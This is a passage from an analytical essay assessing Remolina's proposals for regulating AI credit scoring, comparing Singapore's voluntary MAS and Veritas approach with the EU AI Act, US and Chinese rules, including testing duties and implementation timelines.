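A more serious problem for applicants is that an inference is of little use without an explanation. A borrower who learns that she scored 540 knows she did badly, but not why. In its summary of Remolina's paper, The Regulatory Review notes that some models are so complex that even their owners can't fully interpret them.

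### Lending experiments, equal rules and open banking

People with few past loans have thin credit files. One missed payment damages a thin file much more than a thick one, and a lender who refuses these applicants never learns whether they would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less reliably for historically under-served groups, mainly because of thin data rather than a badly fitted model. This supports Remolina's view that better algorithms won't be enough.

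Remolina proposes experiments in which lenders approve loans to people with relatively low scores and record who repays. The lenders would run them in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms try something new under a regulator's supervision. But some of the borrowers will default, leaving them with a debt and an even worse credit file. A regulator could limit the size of the loans and keep experimental defaults off the borrowers' files, but somebody would still have to pay for the losses.

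Remolina's figures suggest that sandboxes had little track record in this area. Her slides list seven cases (which she gives as 4.5%) among 153 in the first seven cohorts of the sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, and none at MAS. She doesn't state what she counted, though the subject of the lecture suggests AI projects. The figures are also old, and the FCA announced a separate sandbox for AI experiments in 2025. Even so, firms usually join a sandbox to test a product they hope to sell, so they have less reason to join one to make loans they expect to lose money on.

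Remolina's proposal for equal rules concerns technology companies and digital lenders that escape the regulation banks face. They can use their data to find vulnerable people and sell them loans that are easy to get and hard to repay. The MAS Guidelines of 2026 cover all financial institutions, but not lenders outside that category. Bank-style rules could drive out lenders who serve people the banks reject. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) argues that algorithmic scoring can significantly improve the assessment of previously marginalised consumers, and that critics dismiss such benefits too readily. This is a reason to keep the rules light for small loans, but it doesn't justify different rules for two firms that make the same loan.

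Finally, Remolina wants borrowers' data to move between banks and credit scorers through open banking, under the financial regulator's control. Someone with no loans may still have years of rent payments in her bank account, which a lender with access could use to assess her credit. Aggarwal (2020), in *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, warns that lenders' growing reliance on personal data, together with ineffective data protection, already threatens consumers' privacy and autonomy. Data sharing also makes the proxy problem worse, since every new input can carry information about gender, and this strengthens the case for testing outcomes.

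### Whether testing has to be compulsory

If restricting inputs fails, somebody needs to look at outcomes. Lenders might do this voluntarily, so the need alone doesn't show that the law must force them to.

Lenders have some reason to test their models voluntarily. In the simulations by Kelley and colleagues, the models that discriminated more were slightly less profitable, because a lender that rejects reliable women loses their business. A bank that tested its model could find customers it had been turning away. But a slight gain may not be worth the trouble, and the incentive disappears where discrimination is profitable. For example, a lender that infers from a borrower's data that she is desperate and charges her more won't volunteer to test for that kind of discrimination.

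The Regulatory Review reports Remolina's warning that algorithms keep people from finding out that a lender has discriminated against them. This is her best argument for mandatory duties, because discrimination law relies heavily on somebody bringing a claim. The HSBC applicant couldn't even see his own result. If the lender doesn't want to check for discrimination and the borrower can't, the regulator has to make sure it happens. Unlike her argument from the 17,000 observations, this one would hold even if her statistics were wrong.

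She also argues that firms struggle to turn voluntary principles into action. That supports better guidance, which was the purpose of Veritas, as much as it supports law. In July 2022 she considered Veritas "a very good step" towards assessing fairness in credit scoring, according to SMU City Perspectives, although it was unfinished and didn't address all the problems. Her praise is consistent with wanting everyone to use the method, but it also helps the case for waiting. Methods were still changing in 2022, and a detailed legal duty could have fixed an immature one in place. She also stressed that each jurisdiction has its own challenges and needs more empirical study. This is hard to reconcile with her abstract, where the proposals are meant for "any jurisdiction".

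A short duty would avoid most of this. The law could require lenders to test at set intervals, give the regulator the results, and justify their choice of measure, while letting them choose the method. Remolina seems to have wanted something similar, since SMU City Perspectives describes her aim as mandatory guidelines for the sector that still leave companies room to innovate. The World Bank also says that regulators should in principle police the design and use of lending algorithms, but that most don't.

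Data on how many lenders already test their models, and what they do after a bad result, would settle the matter. The Veritas pilots don't provide it because their participants volunteered, but MAS could ask every lender it supervises. Under the 2025 draft of its guidelines, firms would apply each control, including testing, according to its relevance and the system's risk, as Rahmat Lim & Partners explain in *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. A lender that underrates the risk of its own scoring model would therefore also test it less.

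## How she compares Singapore with the EU, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act includes binding duties for credit scoring. When Remolina first compared the EU with Singapore, in her 2022 ECGI post, the Act was still a proposal, and she thought Singapore had made more progress.

### A law without tests, and tests without a law

In the post, Remolina contrasted legislators in the West with regulators in Asia. The EU had proposed the AI Act, and a group of US senators had proposed an Algorithmic Accountability Act, under which the Federal Trade Commission would have collected reports on algorithms. Neither was in force. Asian authorities weren't proposing a legal framework, but they had started building ways to examine AI systems. She thought other regulators could learn from them what an audit should cover.

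Remolina called the EU's approach "principle-based" and said it lacked specific measures for assessing a system in practical use. She objected to this vagueness but did not object in the post to the law being binding. The EU could have kept the legal duty and adopted something like Veritas as the test.

China doesn't fit the contrast well. In Remolina's example, the Cyberspace Administration of China required the 30 largest domestic technology companies to share information about their algorithms. The public learned that ByteDance uses likes and dislikes to choose what people see on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which most users probably knew already. The regulator also collected material it didn't publish, including the companies' assessments of their own algorithms' security. Remolina describes the companies' disclosures but doesn't report any testing of what the algorithms did.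 Singapore is the only one of her examples that really had tests without a law.

But she was right about the missing measures. The EU relies on technical standards to specify how companies should comply, and the European Commission acknowledges that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the late standards as one of the reasons. By then, the Singapore consortium's fairness method for credit scoring had been public for more than five years.

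### Generative AI and the argument for sector rules

In *Generative AI in finance* (2024), Remolina argued that the debate about the risks of generative AI has to be specific to the context and the sector. Generating financial advice, she wrote, has different implications for society from generating an image of a turtle. She proposed a "functional approach" to the risks. In financial regulation, this phrase usually means regulating a service by what it does, whatever technology or type of firm provides it. On that reading, a chatbot that recommends investments would have to meet the standards for investment advice.

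The turtle example supports rules that depend on how people use a system. It doesn't show that each sector needs its own rules, because a general law can also list particular uses and treat them differently.

Remolina's 2025 article compares four jurisdictions. She describes American oversight as fragmented and sector-specific, with no central law governing AI in finance. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires fairness in automated credit decisions, California protects consumers' data, and agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission watch for fraud and poor transparency. China's Interim Measures for generative AI require security assessments and regulate content. The EU places strict duties on high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the personal data involved. Singapore relies on voluntary tools that regulators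 develop with firms.

Her 2025 slides use a simpler scheme from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, which describes the US as market-driven, China as state-driven and the EU as rights-driven, and doesn't include Singapore. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, suggest that Singapore may be staying outside these categories deliberately. It is a small country that imports much of its technology, so voluntary guidance helps it avoid direct conflict with the rules of any of the three.

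### Which of her criticisms apply to Singapore

In her 2025 article, she makes five criticisms of these regimes but applies only one, fragmentation, to all of them. A bank that uses the same model in several countries faces different expectations about bias, explanation and data protection, which raises its costs. Singapore adds another set of expectations, although its voluntary guidance presumably costs a foreign bank less than another statute would.

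She also objects to having one set of rules for every sector, mainly with the EU in mind. She points out that even within finance, a trading algorithm could threaten market stability in a way that a fraud detector does not. Her objection is partly unfair to the EU's AI Act, which treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Her trading example is stronger, because the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights, and an algorithm that sets off a market crash may not violate anyone's rights. Singapore is less open to this criticism because it has guidance specifically for finance, including MindForge.

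Remolina describes American oversight as sector-specific but concludes that only Singapore has a sector focus. She may mean that only Singapore had written guidance about generative AI in finance. Even so, it seems odd to give more weight to a voluntary white paper than to a credit law that binds lenders.

The criticism about self-regulation fits Singapore best, because a bank there could decline to assess its model at all, yet Remolina directs it at the EU and China. By her own account, the Chinese measures require security assessments, which isn't self-regulation in the usual sense. On the EU, she cites reasonable concerns from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who criticised the AI Act for relying too much on self-certification, for weak oversight and for wide exceptions. Wachter also faulted the liability rules that the EU was then proposing for concentrating on material harm and neglecting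 bias and financial loss.

Her next concern is materiality, because regulators tell firms to match their precautions to the risk but don't explain how to measure the harm a generative model might do. She thinks Veritas could help, but it is optional and was designed for predictive AI. The sandbox IMDA launched in 2024 doesn't fill the gap either, because it helps small businesses adopt generative AI and isn't a tool of financial regulation. This was a fair description of Singapore in early 2025. MAS has since issued its Guidelines, which cover all forms of AI and whose draft told firms what to consider when rating each use. Her criticism still partly applies, because a rating doesn't measure the harm.

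Her last criticism concerns fraud by people outside regulated firms. She gives the example of an employee in Hong Kong who transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the company's chief financial officer. She describes the company as a financial services firm, but it was Arup, a British engineering firm. No jurisdiction can solve this problem by supervising banks' AI more closely, because the criminals are the ones using AI for the fraud. Remolina suggests that regulators reconsider how banks and customers share the loss when someone is tricked into authorising a payment. Singapore could do this by changing its payment law, without deciding whether to pass AI statutes.

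Allen and colleagues summarise a study by Luna and co-authors that checked six jurisdictions' official documents on generative AI against 15 governance processes. The results partly support Remolina's account. Singapore's documents covered model testing and ethical design well but had significant gaps in areas such as users' rights and control. Coverage was more comprehensive in the EU and the US, and the US result is hard to reconcile with Remolina's view that American rules don't directly address the risks of generative AI. However, the study measures what documents mention, so a jurisdiction could score well without changing what any bank does.

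### What the AI Act requires of lenders

In her 2025 article, Remolina bases her account of the AI Act on a European Parliament web page from 2023, although the EU adopted the final text in 2024. She correctly describes credit scoring as a high-risk use. Under the Act, the provider of a scoring system must manage the system's risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight, monitor it after release, and examine the data used to train and test it for bias. A bank that builds its own system is the provider. A lender that uses such a system must first assess its effects on people's fundamental rights.

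This is close to what she proposed in 2022, but the duty on bias applies to the data sets, whereas she wanted lenders to test the decisions. A lender could probably meet that duty without ever comparing the loans it approved for men and women, though monitoring after release might reveal a gap between groups.

Her description of who checks high-risk systems needs more correction. In the 2022 post, she wrote that an external "notified body", an assessor designated under the Act, would be involved in auditing them. But according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems for credit scoring, hiring and most other high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III follow an internal control procedure, with no notified body. Of the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve one. Remolina didn't point out in 2025 that Wachter's complaint about self-certification conflicts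 with the 2022 post.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that the design and development process matches the documentation. This is self-assessment, much like a Veritas review, but a European lender breaks the law if it skips the procedure, and the authorities can demand the documents and impose a penalty.

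The Act also makes more allowance for finance than her article suggests. Banks can meet most of the quality management duty by following the internal governance rules they are already subject to. National financial supervisors normally enforce the Act for the high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions use in their services. The 2026 amendments kept this arrangement by exempting those systems from the exclusive control of the EU's AI Office. In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin already checks that firms avoid prohibited practices and follow transparency rules, according to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*.

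The amendments moved the start of the credit scoring duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The remaining dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, shown here beside those of the MAS Guidelines:

| Date | EU AI Act | MAS Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions apply | |
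| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models apply | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules apply and enforcement begins | |
| 7 October 2027 | | Oversight and risk management |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on credit scoring and other Annex III uses apply | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on AI in regulated products apply | |
| 7 October 2028 | | Life cycle controls and staff capability |

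EU lenders are due to face binding duties on testing and documentation ten months before MAS expects firms to have comparable controls in place. In their 2019 speech, Remolina and Seah presented guidance as an answer to slow legislation. In this case, the legislation is due to take effect first, even after a 16-month delay, unless the EU postpones it again.

If a lender puts a scoring model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the lender significantly changes the model's design. Lenders retrain their credit models from time to time, and if retraining on new data doesn't count as a significant change, an old model could stay exempt for years.

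### One law for everyone, or rules for finance

The best argument for a general law is the protection it could give rejected applicants. Under the AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. HSBC's applicant in Singapore had no such right. Remolina notes in her slides that European data protection law also has gaps, since a lender may avoid its duty to notify people about data it inferred itself. A right to an explanation would give such an applicant something to challenge, even if he never saw the inferences.

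A general law also sets a minimum for every sector. Singapore's financial firms have a well-resourced regulator that has worked on AI since 2018, but an employer or a landlord may have no regulator with a similar interest in AI. Job applicants rejected by an algorithm need protection as much as rejected loan applicants do.

The EU's AI Act also covers firms that a financial regulator can't reach. It applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That includes software companies that sell credit models and lenders without a banking licence. MAS instead holds the financial institution responsible for the AI it buys, which works only if the institution can get enough information from the seller. Remolina warned in 2025 that a few companies supply the models underlying generative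 AI, and that many of them are beyond the reach of financial regulators. That is a good reason to want a general law, though she doesn't present it as one.

Her case for sector rules is also strong. A financial supervisor understands lending, can ask for repayment records and can consider how changing a credit model would affect a bank's losses. It could also choose a fairness measure suited to loans, which would be difficult in a law that also covers hiring and education. Someone also has to deal with risks to the financial system, such as many firms following the same AI-generated analysis and mispricing the same assets.

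The two approaches can mostly coexist. Parliament can impose the duty and penalties, and the financial supervisor can specify the tests and enforce them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's banking supervisors, began comparing the AI Act with banking and payments law in January 2025, focusing on credit scoring, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025). It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. That is encouraging, though a bank could still have to document the same thing twice to comply with both sets of rules.

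The amended EU AI Act and Remolina's 2022 proposal could conflict over sensitive data. Under the Act, a firm may process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. It must not let other parties access the data, and must delete it when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A supervisor following Remolina's proposal would want lenders to repeat their tests, and might want an outside auditor to check them. The lender may then have to collect the data again for each test, and the auditor may not be able to see it. Gender is outside this category of data, so the problem would mainly affect tests for discrimination by ethnicity, religion or health.

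A general law is also harder to adjust. MAS can drop an expectation it finds useless, whereas a European supervisor can't waive a duty in the Act. Firms would welcome MAS's flexibility, but it means a borrower can't count on the protection lasting.

At the end of the 2025 article, Remolina asks for a "more harmonized, sector-specific approach with enforcement mechanisms". The AI Act provides enforcement and harmonises the rules within the EU. She could accept it as a base and still want financial supervisors to add the measures it lacks. Her 2022 complaint is also best read this way.

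### Whether other countries could copy Singapore

In her 2025 paper on auditing, Remolina writes that one limitation of Singapore's model is that it is difficult to replicate in larger or more fragmented jurisdictions. Allen and colleagues, who work at the same university, call it an open question whether the approach would work in economies with different sizes and regulatory cultures. They warn that parts of it may not translate to other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

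Singapore's method depends on cooperation, so the size of its market matters. MAS can bring a couple of dozen large institutions into a consortium and know most of the important firms in its market. The United States has thousands of banks, and several federal agencies and 50 states share financial regulation. A consortium of the same size there would leave out nearly every firm, and its members might answer to different regulators.

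The government's power behind the guidance is probably more important. Allen and colleagues stress that Singapore's government can intervene quickly when it thinks it has to, and they cite its decisive action on crypto assets. They expect that a scandal could quickly lead to rules for a particular sector. Banks in Singapore have a reason to follow voluntary guidance because the government could soon make it compulsory. In a country where a new law takes years and may never pass, banks would have much less reason to follow the same guidance.

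Other countries have borrowed parts of Singapore's approach. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024 that closely resembles Singapore's Model Framework, and any lender can download the Veritas software for free. But ASEAN's members differ greatly in wealth, legal systems and regulatory capacity, so the same guide could lead to careful audits in one country and have no effect in another. Allen and colleagues think it is too early to judge Singapore's own results, and they suggest that Singapore may need stronger accountability measures as AI spreads. A large country could use Singapore's methods for fairness tests, but it would have a greater need than Singapore for a law requiring lenders to run them.
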